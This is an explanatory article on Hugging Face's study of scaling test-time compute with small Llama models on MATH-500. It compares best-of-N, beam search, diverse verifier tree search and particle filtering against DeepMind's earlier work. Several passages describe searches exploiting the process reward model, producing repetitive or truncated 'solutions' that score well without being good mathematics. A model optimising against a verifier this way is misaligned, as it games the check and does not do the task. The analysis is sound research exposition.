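# Hugging Face's "Scaling test-time compute with open models" study

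## What the study set out to reproduce and what it used

*Scaling test-time compute with open models* studies how much better a small language model does on mathematics problems when it uses more computation on each answer. Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush of Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and datasets for anyone to download, published it as a blog post on 16 December 2024. They released the code with it as *Search and Learn* (2024). Their main result was that versions of Meta's Llama model with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters could outscore versions with 8 billion and 70 billion, respectively, on a set of 500 competition problems.

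A language model uses computation during training and again whenever it answers a prompt. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine its output (a "1B" model has about one billion of them). To answer, the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs a calculation over its parameters for each. This computation is called test-time compute. Writing 256 solutions to a problem takes roughly 256 times as much test-time compute as writing one, and does not change the parameters.

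For some years, developers had improved their models mainly by spending more on training. Hugging Face argued that this was becoming too expensive, and pointed to OpenAI's o1, whose results on hard mathematics problems improved steadily as it computed for longer. OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained o1. Google DeepMind had published a method that produced gains of a similar kind, but it used closed models and did not release code. Hugging Face wanted a version that outsiders could run. On Hacker News, Rush was modest about the link to o1, saying that open-source developers did not know how to build such a model, "but we are reimplementing several possible directions to try".

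### Two routes, of which Hugging Face took one

The DeepMind paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024), covers two ways to spend test-time compute. The model can revise its own answer repeatedly, writing each new attempt with the earlier ones in view. It can also write many complete or partial solutions, which a second model, the verifier, scores to select which to keep.

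Revision did not work when an ordinary model was simply told to correct itself. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune (train further) a model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Even then, the model changed about 38% of its correct answers back to incorrect ones, so they added a step to select the best attempt in each chain of revisions. Hugging Face left revision out because, according to a Notion copy of its post, *Scaling Test Time Compute*, the method usually needs a model with a built-in capacity for it. The team considered search against a verifier more flexible, although limited by the verifier's quality.

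For the search half, Snell and colleagues used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, to solve problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model as the verifier, a process reward model (PRM) that scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Their comparison of search methods used a generation budget (the number of solutions or parallel partial solutions allowed per problem) of up to 256.

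Their baseline was best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and uses the PRM to select among them. They used the weighted form, which sums the scores of solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. They compared this with beam search, which uses the PRM to score unfinished solutions and extends only those with the highest scores. They also tried lookahead search, which generates a few steps ahead before scoring the current one.

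### Difficulty levels

The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the particular model, so Snell and colleagues needed a measure of difficulty. MATH comes with hand-assigned difficulty labels, but these predicted the benefit of extra compute less well than the model's own success rate. The researchers had PaLM 2-S* write 2,048 solutions to each of the 500 test questions and ranked the questions by the share of solutions that were correct. They then divided the ranking into five equal difficulty levels of about 100 questions each, with level 1 the easiest.

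This version, which Snell and colleagues call oracle difficulty, requires the correct answers, which aren't available for new questions. They also built a predicted version, which replaces the share correct with the average PRM score of the final answers over the same 2,048 samples. The predicted version is usable in principle but requires a lot of compute. The 2,048 samples are eight times the largest budget in the comparison, and the paper doesn't count the compute they require.

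"Compute-optimal" scaling means using whichever method does best at each difficulty level and budget. Picking the best method and scoring it on the same questions would let luck inflate the result, so Snell and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation. They split each level's questions in half, picked the best method on one half and measured it on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the scores. Each choice therefore rests on only about fifty questions.

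### What DeepMind found

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget. Snell and colleagues attribute the decline to the search exploiting the PRM, since a stronger search finds more text that scores well without being good mathematics. In some of their examples the search produced repetitive steps with little content, and in others it produced "solutions" of only one or two steps.

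The results by difficulty fit that account. On levels 1 and 2, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while on levels 3 and 4 it consistently outperformed best-of-N. No method made much progress on level 5, because the model hardly ever wrote a correct solution for the verifier to choose.

Choosing the method by difficulty level reduced the compute needed by more than fourfold compared with best-of-N, according to the abstract. The detailed results for search are a little weaker. The compute-optimal choice could "nearly outperform" best-of-N with up to four times less compute, for instance 16 generations against 64. The clear fourfold saving came from revision, the half that Hugging Face did not reproduce. Oracle and predicted difficulty gave similar curves at low budgets, but predicted difficulty lost some of the benefit at higher budgets.

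The paper's other well-known result is a comparison with a model about 14 times larger at equal FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit for counting computation). The larger model answered each question once by greedy decoding, that is, by always taking the most probable next token. The smaller one received enough extra test-time compute to make the totals equal, and the totals include training. For a model with P parameters, Snell and colleagues put training at 6 × P × (training tokens) and use at 2 × P × (generated tokens). A model M times larger costs M times as much on both counts, so the smaller model may multiply its test-time compute by

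M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14 and the paper's three values of R (0.16, 0.79 and 22), the multiplier comes to about 258, 63 and 16. Most of the generous allowance at low R is money saved on training. Somebody who downloads two finished models saves nothing there, and for that person the multiplier is simply 14.

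On these terms, Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time compute was the better use of resources for easy and intermediate questions, or where R is small, and that a larger model was better for hard questions or heavy use. In the ICLR version, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the sizes of the effects, and also doubled the compute counted for each generated token to account for calls to the verifier. For search, the relative change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 19.1% on easy questions at low R to a loss of 52.9% on hard questions at high R. They also said it was unclear how far the findings extend beyond mathematics and other domains where answers are easy to check.

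### How a process reward model learns to score steps

Training a PRM requires solutions with a label on every step. People wrote the labels for the first PRMs, which is slow and costly for competition mathematics. Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on a public set of such labels, PRM800K, and found that even best-of-N could easily exploit it. They suspected a mismatch between the solutions in that set, which GPT-4 had written, and those PaLM 2 writes.

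They instead used a method from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) that needs no human labels. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, the method has a model finish the partial solution ending at that step several times, producing continuations called rollouts, and checks each final answer against the known one.

Suppose the problem is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, and the step being labelled correctly gives the radius as 3. A model continues from that step four times. Three continuations reach the right answer, (3, π/2), and one gets the angle wrong and reaches (3, 3π/2), so the step's label is 3/4 = 0.75. If the step had given the radius as 9, all four continuations would probably have failed and the label would have been 0. Training then moves the PRM's score r for each step towards the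 label y by minimising the cross-entropy loss −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Wang and colleagues call a label of 0.75 a soft estimate. Their hard estimate is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does, so the step above would get a 1. They trained with hard labels for convenience, because a language model can then learn the task as ordinary text prediction, with one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". When they checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand, the labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, since a bad step then has more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

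The PRM in the Hugging Face study comes from RLHFlow, an open-source project on reward models, and was trained on hard labels, whereas DeepMind used soft labels from 16 rollouts per step. According to RLHFlow's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling* documentation, the developers sampled 15 solutions to each of about 15,000 training problems and then 16 completions from every intermediate step. They marked a step "+" if at least one completion was correct and "−" if all were wrong. The PRM takes a solution formatted as a conversation in which each user turn contains one step and each reply is a single "+" or "−". A step's score is the probability that the PRM assigns to "+" as the reply.

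Hugging Face describes this score as the probability that a step eventually reaches the correct answer, which is accurate for soft labels. With hard labels, the PRM learns to estimate the chance that at least one of 16 attempts from that step succeeds. That chance is 81% for a step from which one attempt in ten succeeds, and more than 99% for a step with a 30% success rate. In theory, then, the scores should bunch near the top and separate good steps from middling ones rather poorly. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on the two kinds of label.

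### The models and data in the Hugging Face study

The policy models, which write the solutions, were Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Paniego, in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Longer Thinking in LLMs*, a tutorial built on the study's code, gives the verifier's full name: RLHFlow's *Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data* (2024). RLHFlow had uploaded it on 8 November 2024, five weeks before the study appeared, so Hugging Face trained no verifier of its own for these experiments. According to the model card, RLHFlow started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it for one pass over the DeepSeek set of labelled solutions. (The card's first line mentions data from a different model, Mistral, but the linked dataset and the PRM's own name both point to DeepSeek.)

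The verifier is thus much larger than either policy model, which affects how much compute the headline comparison involves. It was also trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-Math 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which also wrote the completions used to label each step. A high score therefore means that DeepSeek-Math could probably reach the right answer from that step, but Llama 1B may not be able to. Snell and colleagues blamed this sort of mismatch for the failure of PRM800K. RLHFlow's own tests suggest that the loss in accuracy can be small. When choosing among 1,024 DeepSeek-Math solutions on MATH, a PRM trained on DeepSeek data reached 58.1%, and one trained on Mistral data reached 56.9%. That difference was still enough to remove the PRM's advantage over majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer without a verifier and scored 57.4%.

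The test problems were MATH-500, the same 500 questions that DeepMind used. Hugging Face ran each search method at budgets from 1 to 256 and repeated the generation with five random seeds to estimate the variance between runs. This variance reflects only the chance involved in sampling solutions. The choice of these particular 500 questions is a separate source of uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

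| | DeepMind, August 2024 | Hugging Face, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Revision and search | Search only |
| Policy model | PaLM 2-S* | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B Instruct |
| Verifier for search | PRM fine-tuned from PaLM 2-S* | RLHFlow's PRM, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Author of the verifier's training solutions | PaLM 2-S* | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
| Step labels | Soft, 16 rollouts | Hard, 16 rollouts |
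| Test questions | 500 from MATH | The same 500 (MATH-500) |
| Search budget | Up to 256 | 1 to 256, five seeds |
| Difficulty levels | Oracle and predicted | Oracle |
| Larger rival | About 14 times the size, at equal FLOPs | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct, FLOPs not matched |

In the 2025 version of their paper, Snell and colleagues cite the Hugging Face study as an independent reproduction of their main findings. Hugging Face ran its own experiments on different models, though Beeching, Tunstall and Rush thank Snell and his co-author Aviral Kumar for many discussions and for sharing implementation details.

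## Running the code and choosing among complete solutions

Users install *Search and Learn* from source by copying the repository from GitHub, creating a Python 3.11 environment and installing the code there. They must also log in to a Hugging Face account because Llama 3.2 1B Instruct is a gated model, which they can download only after requesting access.

The repository consists mostly of scripts that run the experiments and "recipes" that configure them. Each recipe is a YAML file (a plain-text list of settings) with all the parameters for one run. The policy model runs on vLLM, an open-source library for fast text generation. Of the three search functions, `best_of_n` scores complete solutions, while `beam_search` and `dvts` also use scores to steer the policy model during generation.

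A single question takes only a few lines of code. This is a shortened adaptation of the example by Paniego:

```python
from vllm import LLM
from sal.config import Config
from sal.models.reward_models import RLHFFlow
from sal.search import best_of_n

llm = LLM(model="meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct", gpu_memory_utilization=0.5)
prm = RLHFFlow("RLHFlow/Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data")

config = Config()
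config.n = 32
question = "What is the sum of the first 50 odd numbers?"
result = best_of_n(x={"problem": [question]}, config=config, llm=llm, prm=prm)
print(result["pred"][0])
```

The policy model writes 32 solutions, the PRM scores them, and the last line prints the chosen one. The setting of 0.5 limits vLLM to half the GPU's memory, which leaves room for the PRM. At two bytes per parameter, the PRM's weights take up about 16 GB, compared with roughly 2.5 GB for the policy model. Paniego also turns on prefix caching, so vLLM can reuse its calculations for the prompt that all 32 solutions share. The tutorial uses an A100, a data-centre GPU, on Google's Colab service.

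Hugging Face created the repository on 9 December 2024, a week before the post appeared, and used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. As of October 2025, the code had last changed on 22 May 2025. Hugging Face had published no numbered releases, and the only listed dependency with a fixed version was latex2sympy2, which reads mathematical formulas. A new installation may therefore use newer libraries than those used for the 2024 results.

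### The prompt and the greedy baseline

The study measures the gains from sampling against greedy decoding, so the greedy score had to be accurate. The team first used a short prompt that told Llama 1B to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box, the format MATH requires. With this prompt, accuracy was far below the 30.6% Meta had reported for the model. Hugging Face says that switching to the prompt from Meta's own evaluations "made all the difference".

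Meta's prompt calls for a concise solution to problems that need two steps or fewer. For longer problems, each step must have a numbered heading, followed by a brief explanation and calculations. Every solution must end with the same sentence, which contains the boxed answer.

If the team had kept the first prompt, the benefit of extra compute could have looked larger than it was, because sampling many solutions can make up for formatting failures. This happened with one problem in *Best-of-N Weighted Selection on MATH-500*, an internship exercise at Hugging Face that repeated part of the study on 20 problems. Greedy decoding failed the problem because the model never boxed its answer. Five of 16 sampled solutions gave the correct answer, "ellipse", and the exercise counted the problem as a gain for sampling.

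### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose among N solutions is to return the most frequent answer. *Majority of the Bests* (2025), a paper on answer selection, traces this method to 2022 work that called it self-consistency.

Voting is only useful if the solutions differ, so the policy model must sometimes choose a token other than the most probable one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often it does. The model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, they have about 65%, 28% and 7% at T = 0.8. As T approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%, which is greedy decoding. Hugging Face used 0.8 because at 1.0 the model would start writing Chinese characters midway through a solution, which lowered accuracy. Each solution could be up to 2,048 tokens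 long, so 256 solutions to one problem could total 524,288 tokens.

With one or two samples, majority voting did worse than greedy decoding. At N = 1, the only solution is sampled at temperature 0.8, which makes a correct answer less likely than under greedy decoding. At N = 2, the result is still always the first sample's answer, because the team's published code breaks ties in favor of the answer that appeared first. Voting can change the result only when there are at least three samples.

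A single sampled solution does not always do worse than greedy decoding. In the 20-problem exercise, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B as the policy model, one sampled solution was right 51.5% of the time on average, against 45% for greedy decoding, a difference of only about 1.3 problems.

Majority voting clearly beat greedy decoding at larger budgets, but its gains began to flatten at about N = 64. Hugging Face attributed this to problems that need subtle reasoning and to errors that recur across solutions. Recurring errors limit accuracy because voting selects the most common answer. If the model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if a single wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. Accuracy therefore levels off near the share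 of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

### Recognising equal answers

Counting votes requires deciding when two answers are the same. For example, 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number written differently. Suppose three solutions end in 1/√3, three in √3/3 and four in √3. If votes are counted by matching text, √3 wins with four votes, even though six of the ten solutions agree on another value.

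The usual way to test whether two answers are equal is to convert them into expressions in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, subtract one from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. This works for a few answers, but 256 answers form 32,640 possible pairs, and the team found that comparing them sometimes took longer than generating the solutions. Hugging Face instead simplified each answer once, converted it back to LaTeX and counted identical results, which takes only 256 simplifications. This is somewhat less reliable because SymPy simplifies using heuristics and does not guarantee that equal expressions end up in the same form, so votes for the same answer may still be split.

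The internship exercise skipped this step and compared raw strings. It marked some correct answers wrong because of missing braces in a fraction or an extra space in an interval, so all its scores are probably a little low.

### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N chooses an answer using the verifier's scores instead of a vote count. The verifier is usually an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score. Hugging Face instead used the process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, to keep the comparison with step-by-step search fair. The three common ways to reduce a PRM's step scores to a single number are to take the lowest, multiply them all, or keep only the last.

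A correct solution whose three steps score 0.40, 0.60 and 0.98 has a minimum of 0.40, a product of about 0.24 and a last score of 0.98. For a PRM trained on rollouts, it makes sense to use the last score. An early score of 0.40 may only mean that the hard part of the problem was still to come, and that doubt is out of date once the solution gets past it. The minimum still reflects the doubt, and the product counts it again at every step. The product also penalises length, since ten steps at 0.90 give about 0.35 and five give about 0.59.

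Nothing follows the final answer, so the label on the last step depends only on whether that answer is right. A commenter on Hacker News similarly said that a verifier trained on rollouts can score either a partial solution or a complete one. Using the last score also avoids the weakness of the RLHFlow PRM's hard labels, because all 16 continuations have the same answer on the last step, so the hard and soft labels are the same.

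The team tried all three reductions and found, as DeepMind had, that the last score worked best. DeepMind attributed this to training its PRM on soft labels, but that cannot fully explain the result, because the RLHFlow PRM was trained on hard ones. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues also trained on hard labels but used the minimum score. Hugging Face limited its finding to "our choice of task and PRM".

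Anyone who uses a different PRM should therefore test the choice again. H4, the Hugging Face team behind the study, later trained two PRMs from the 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. It trained both on PRM800K, the set of human step labels that had worked poorly for DeepMind. Each label is a person's judgment of the step itself, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily lower the last step's score. Using the minimum or product of the step scores may therefore be safer.

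Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct-PRM-0.2* shows how to use the larger PRM. The user joins the problem and the steps so far with blank lines, and the PRM classifies the latest step as true or false. In the card's example, it accepts the first three steps of an algebra problem and rejects the fourth, matching the human labels. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct-PRM-0.2* repeats the example with the same outcome. Neither card reports benchmark accuracy, so it is hard to tell how either PRM would compare with the RLHFlow PRM used in the study.

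H4 trained both with TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models. The *TRL documentation* now lists the PRM trainer as experimental, and the *Experimental* page warns that any release may change or remove such features without notice.

### Best-of-N, plain and weighted

Plain best-of-N returns the answer of the single solution with the highest score. The weighted form, which DeepMind used as its baseline, can be written as

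â = argmax over a of Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a), for i = 1 to N.

Here aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, sᵢ is its score, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if solution i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. If every score is 1, the formula reduces to majority voting. Replacing the sum with a maximum gives plain best-of-N.

The three rules can each pick a different answer from the same solutions. Suppose six solutions end in three different answers:

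| Answer | PRM scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | **0.95** | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70, 0.65 | 2 | 0.70 | **1.35** |
| C | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | **3** | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Majority voting picks C, although the PRM gives all three of its solutions low scores. Plain best-of-N picks A because one solution with that answer has the highest score. Weighted best-of-N picks B, which two solutions support with fairly high scores. Weighted best-of-N can still pick a poor answer if enough solutions share it. For example, fourteen solutions scoring 0.10 each would add up to 1.40 and beat B.

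Hugging Face found that the weighted rule consistently outperformed the plain one for Llama 1B, especially at larger budgets. The plain rule picks the single highest-scoring solution, so each extra solution is another chance for the PRM to overrate a mistake. If one solution in a hundred is wrong but scores higher than every correct one, the chance of drawing at least one such solution is about 4% with four samples and 92% with 256. Under the weighted rule, a single overrated mistake has to beat the combined score of all the solutions that share the correct answer.

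The internship exercise produced the same order on its 20 problems, using 16 samples per problem and a 1.5B PRM from Skywork. Greedy decoding solved 9, plain best-of-N 11, majority voting 12 and weighted best-of-N 13. On one number theory problem, only 5 of the 16 solutions had the correct answer, but their scores added up to the largest total. Patiño, Reedi and Tunstall say in *ML Intern Takes Our Post-Training Internship Test* that weighted best-of-N overcomes single wrong solutions that score highly. This explanation is plausible, but leads of one or two problems out of 20 could easily be due to chance. Weighted best-of-N's advantage over majority voting may also depend on the models, since an independent rerun, *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp* (2024), found the two about equal for Qwen models.

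Even with the weighted rule at N = 256, Llama 1B was still less accurate than Llama 8B. Hugging Face noted that the gains from best-of-N were already starting to level off.

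## Searching step by step with a process reward model

Best-of-N uses the PRM only after the policy model has finished writing, so a solution that goes wrong in its second step still runs to the end and uses part of the compute budget. Beam search reduces this waste by using the PRM during generation.

### Beam search

Hugging Face copied DeepMind's settings. According to notes on the study by the blogger long8v, the team ran beam search at budgets (N) of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with a temperature of 0.8 and a limit of 40 steps. The beam width, M, is the number of next steps that the policy model writes for each partial solution still in the search, and the team fixed it at 4. The procedure is:

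1. The policy model writes N first steps independently. Each one ends at a line break or a blank line.
2. The PRM scores every partial solution. As in best-of-N, only its latest score counts.
3. The search keeps the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The policy model writes M next steps for each survivor, which brings the total back to N.
5. Stages 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions end or reach 40 steps.
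6. The PRM ranks the finished solutions to select an answer. DeepMind used weighted best-of-N here.

With M = 4, the search discards three quarters of its partial solutions in every round. At N = 4 it keeps only one, so it follows a single path and picks the best of four continuations each time. At N = 256 it keeps 64.

Beam search generates about as much text as best-of-N at the same N, but the PRM may have to process much more. For a solution with ten steps of equal length, the PRM processes ten steps in best-of-N. In beam search, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps if it starts from the beginning of the partial solution in every round. Storing its earlier calculations avoids most of this repetition. The budget N does not include the PRM's computation for either method.

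### Two faults in the Llama chat template

A chat template converts a conversation into the single string that the model reads, with markers where each turn begins and ends. In beam search, the policy model stops after every step and then continues its unfinished reply, so the template must reproduce that reply exactly. The Hugging Face team lost "a few days of our lives" to problems caused by two defaults in the Llama 3 template.

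The template trims line breaks from the end of every assistant turn, but those line breaks separate one step from the next. Without them, the model has to continue from the last character of the previous step instead of starting a new line. This causes what Hugging Face calls "peculiar outputs" from the second step onwards.

The other fault is harder to notice. The template puts a start token at the front of the string, and vLLM then adds a second one. Hugging Face found that this "completely ruins performance" while the text still looks mostly coherent, so the main symptom is low accuracy. Printing the token numbers reveals the fault, since Llama 3's start token, number 128000, should appear only once. In *two BOS token id is right?*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, hpsun reported finding it in both of the first two positions. The damage may depend on the setup. In another forum thread,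 about a Llama preprocessor, a reply said that the extra token didn't seem to affect quality much and suggested removing it with `add_special_tokens=False`. Hugging Face instead rewrote the template so that it neither trims line breaks nor adds a start token.

### Results for the 1B model

With these faults fixed, beam search at N = 4 was as accurate as best-of-N at N = 16, and at N = 16 it matched best-of-N at N = 256. Hugging Face describes these results as 4 times and 16 times more compute-efficient. The second ratio is large partly because best-of-N was levelling off, so even a small lead in accuracy corresponds to a big difference in N.

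Beam search matched Llama 3.1 8B at N = 32, and its accuracy reached nearly 55%, compared with 30.6% for greedy decoding. The four budgets in long8v's list don't include 32, so Hugging Face may have read that value of N off the curve between 16 and 64.

Beam search gave consistent gains on problems at difficulty levels 3 to 5. On easier problems, it tended to do worse than best-of-N and even majority voting, especially at large compute budgets.

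This matches the pattern DeepMind found on levels 1 to 4, but not DeepMind's lack of progress on level 5. Hugging Face also judged beam search clearly better than best-of-N overall, whereas DeepMind's beam search often fell below best-of-N at high budgets.

Level 5 improved in Hugging Face's study but barely moved in DeepMind's, and it is not clear why. Each study ranked the problems by its own policy model's success rate, so there is no reason to expect level 5 to be easier for Llama 1B. The verifier may be part of the reason. Unlike DeepMind's PRM, Hugging Face's was built from a larger model than the policy model and learned from a mathematics specialist, so it may recognise good steps that Llama 1B rarely writes, though neither study tested this.

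### Why a larger search can do worse

Snell and colleagues suggest that, because the PRM scores most easy solutions correctly, searching harder mainly amplifies the spurious features the PRM has learned to reward. Hugging Face examined the trees from beam search and found that if a single step received a high score, the whole tree collapsed onto it.

This collapse can happen quickly. Each surviving partial solution produces four continuations, and if all four survive, they produce sixteen in the next round. At N = 16, the search keeps four candidates each round, so all four can come from one partial solution after a single round. At N = 256, it keeps 64, and all of them can come from one partial solution after three rounds.

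The two explanations are compatible. If the PRM were always right, a collapse would be harmless, because the surviving line of reasoning would be a good one. The PRM's errors also matter more when one error can eliminate every alternative.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes mathematically how such errors lead the search to select bad partial solutions. It treats a PRM score as the true value of a partial solution plus a bias and a random error. As in plain best-of-N, adding candidates gives a bad one more chances to outscore every good one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 4 averages about 1.0 standard deviations above zero, the largest of 16 about 1.8, and the largest of 256 about 2.8. Keeping several partial solutions gives some protection, since several errors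 must then coincide to eliminate every good one. That protection should be weaker when the solutions kept are nearly identical and their PRM scores are all wrong in the same way.

There is evidence that continuations of the same partial solution are often nearly identical. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They converted the continuations of each partial solution into vectors and compared them in pairs. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. More similar continuations also led to fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation close to −0.5. Correct solutions to easy problems like these naturally resemble each other, so continuations may be less similar on competition mathematics.

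The verifier's mistakes can also make beam search perform worse than plain repeated sampling. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the two methods in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using DeepSeekMath 7B and Mistral 7B. On GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one complete solution, but trailed by about 5 points when each produced 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. They also examined failed searches on MATH that used a related verifier, trained on final outcomes. In 77% to 80% of these failures, the verifier at some stage discarded every partial solution that could still have reached the right answer.

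These comparisons measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Coverage favours repeated sampling because it rewards variety and doesn't test whether a method can pick out the right answer. The results therefore show that beam search loses correct solutions as it is scaled up, but not that its final answers would be 30 points worse.

### Diverse verifier tree search

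Hugging Face's remedy for the collapse was to stop partial solutions from competing across the whole search. Its variant, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), works as follows:

1. The search divides the budget into N/M separate trees, each with M first steps.
2. In each tree, the PRM scores the M steps and the search keeps only the best one.
3. The policy model writes M next steps from it, and the search again keeps the best.
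4. Stage 3 repeats in every tree until its solution ends or reaches the step limit.

Take N = 16 and M = 4, and suppose that both methods have reached the second step with the same four partial solutions, A to D. Each has four continuations, with these scores:

| Partial solution | Scores of its continuations | Beam search keeps | DVTS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 | all four | 0.92 |
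| B | 0.80, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 | none | 0.80 |
| C | 0.74, 0.70, 0.38, 0.30 | none | 0.74 |
| D | 0.66, 0.52, 0.47, 0.21 | none | 0.66 |

Beam search keeps the best four of the sixteen wherever they come from, and here they all come from A. If A contains a mistake that the PRM missed, all sixteen final solutions will inherit it. DVTS keeps one continuation in each tree, so B, C and D can still produce the right answer. But if A is the only correct start, beam search uses its whole remaining budget on A, while DVTS uses three quarters of its budget on B, C and D.

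DVTS also limits the effect of a step that the reward model overrates, because each choice is among only four candidates, however large N is. In a beam search at N = 256, one line of reasoning may come to dominate because its first step was the most overrated of 256.

For Llama 1B, beam search was best at small N across the difficulty levels, and DVTS was better than beam search at large N. DVTS helped most on easy and medium problems at large N, where beam search had been weak. According to long8v, beam search did better overall on the hardest problems. At N = 4 there is only one tree, so the two procedures are the same. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), which tests these methods with other PRMs, cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues that similarly found adding parallel trees more effective than widening the beam for the same budget.

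Partial solutions that begin with the same text can share the model's stored calculations for that text. A drawback of separate trees, according to *ETS* (2025), a paper on more efficient tree search, is that they reduce this sharing. The effect may be hard to see in Hugging Face's own code, where other researchers found that beam search ran slower than DVTS at the same budget.

### Sampling partial solutions instead of ranking them

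In a February 2025 paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (later retitled *Rollout Roulette*), Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues argue that search methods rely too heavily on the PRM. Their method, particle filtering, replaces the ranking with a random draw. It extends N partial solutions by one step, scores them, and then draws N of them with replacement. A high-scoring partial solution may be drawn several times, but a low-scoring one can also survive.

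The chance that a draw selects partial solution i is

exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ),

where wᵢ is its score from the PRM. With scores between 0 and 1, this is gentler than sampling in direct proportion to them. A partial solution that scores 0.9 comes up only about 2.2 times as often as one that scores 0.1, whereas direct proportion would make it nine times.

Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with DVTS on MATH-500 at a budget of 64. All the methods used the same verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

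| Policy model | Greedy | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Puri and colleagues' abstract reports that particle filtering has a scaling rate 4 to 16 times better than deterministic search. Both ends of this range come from comparisons with DVTS. With Llama 1B, DVTS needed a budget of 32 to match particle filtering at 8, and with Llama 8B it needed 128. Puri and colleagues did not run plain beam search, partly because Hugging Face had already reported that DVTS was better above a budget of 16.

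The leads of 6.8 and 8.7 points for the Llama models are too large to be explained by the choice of 500 questions, but the leads of about 2 points for the Qwen models could be due to it. Puri and colleagues also chose the PRM, and the way of reading its scores, by how well particle filtering did on 100 MATH-500 questions, which may have favoured their method. Their results are therefore good evidence against DVTS with the Qwen PRM, but the size of the gap could differ with Hugging Face's RLHFlow verifier, which they tried and rejected.

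*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that, despite its random draws, particle filtering with an imperfect PRM also tends to commit too early and lose diversity. The paper proposes a version that actively preserves diversity, and this version did better on AIME 2025 with a small Qwen model.

### Tests in which search did not beat best-of-N

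Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found no benefit from search. They tested Qwen2.5-Math 7B with the same Qwen PRM on 23 benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2025. Plain best-of-N with eight solutions averaged 72.7%. Two versions of beam search averaged 71.8% and 71.9%, not significantly different from best-of-N, and generated about 2.5 times as many tokens. On MATH alone, best-of-N scored 88.2% and beam search just under 87%.

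They trace the problem to the PRM's scores for early steps. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can rely on the final score, but beam search has to act on the early ones. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect PRM could not predict the outcome as well while it is still open. The PRM was also less reliable on benchmarks other than GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems.

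This result does not directly contradict Hugging Face's, because Cinquin and colleagues studied one pair of models and did not test DVTS or the large budgets. Their beam search kept four partial solutions and sampled six continuations of each, which is N = 24 and M = 6 in Hugging Face's terms.

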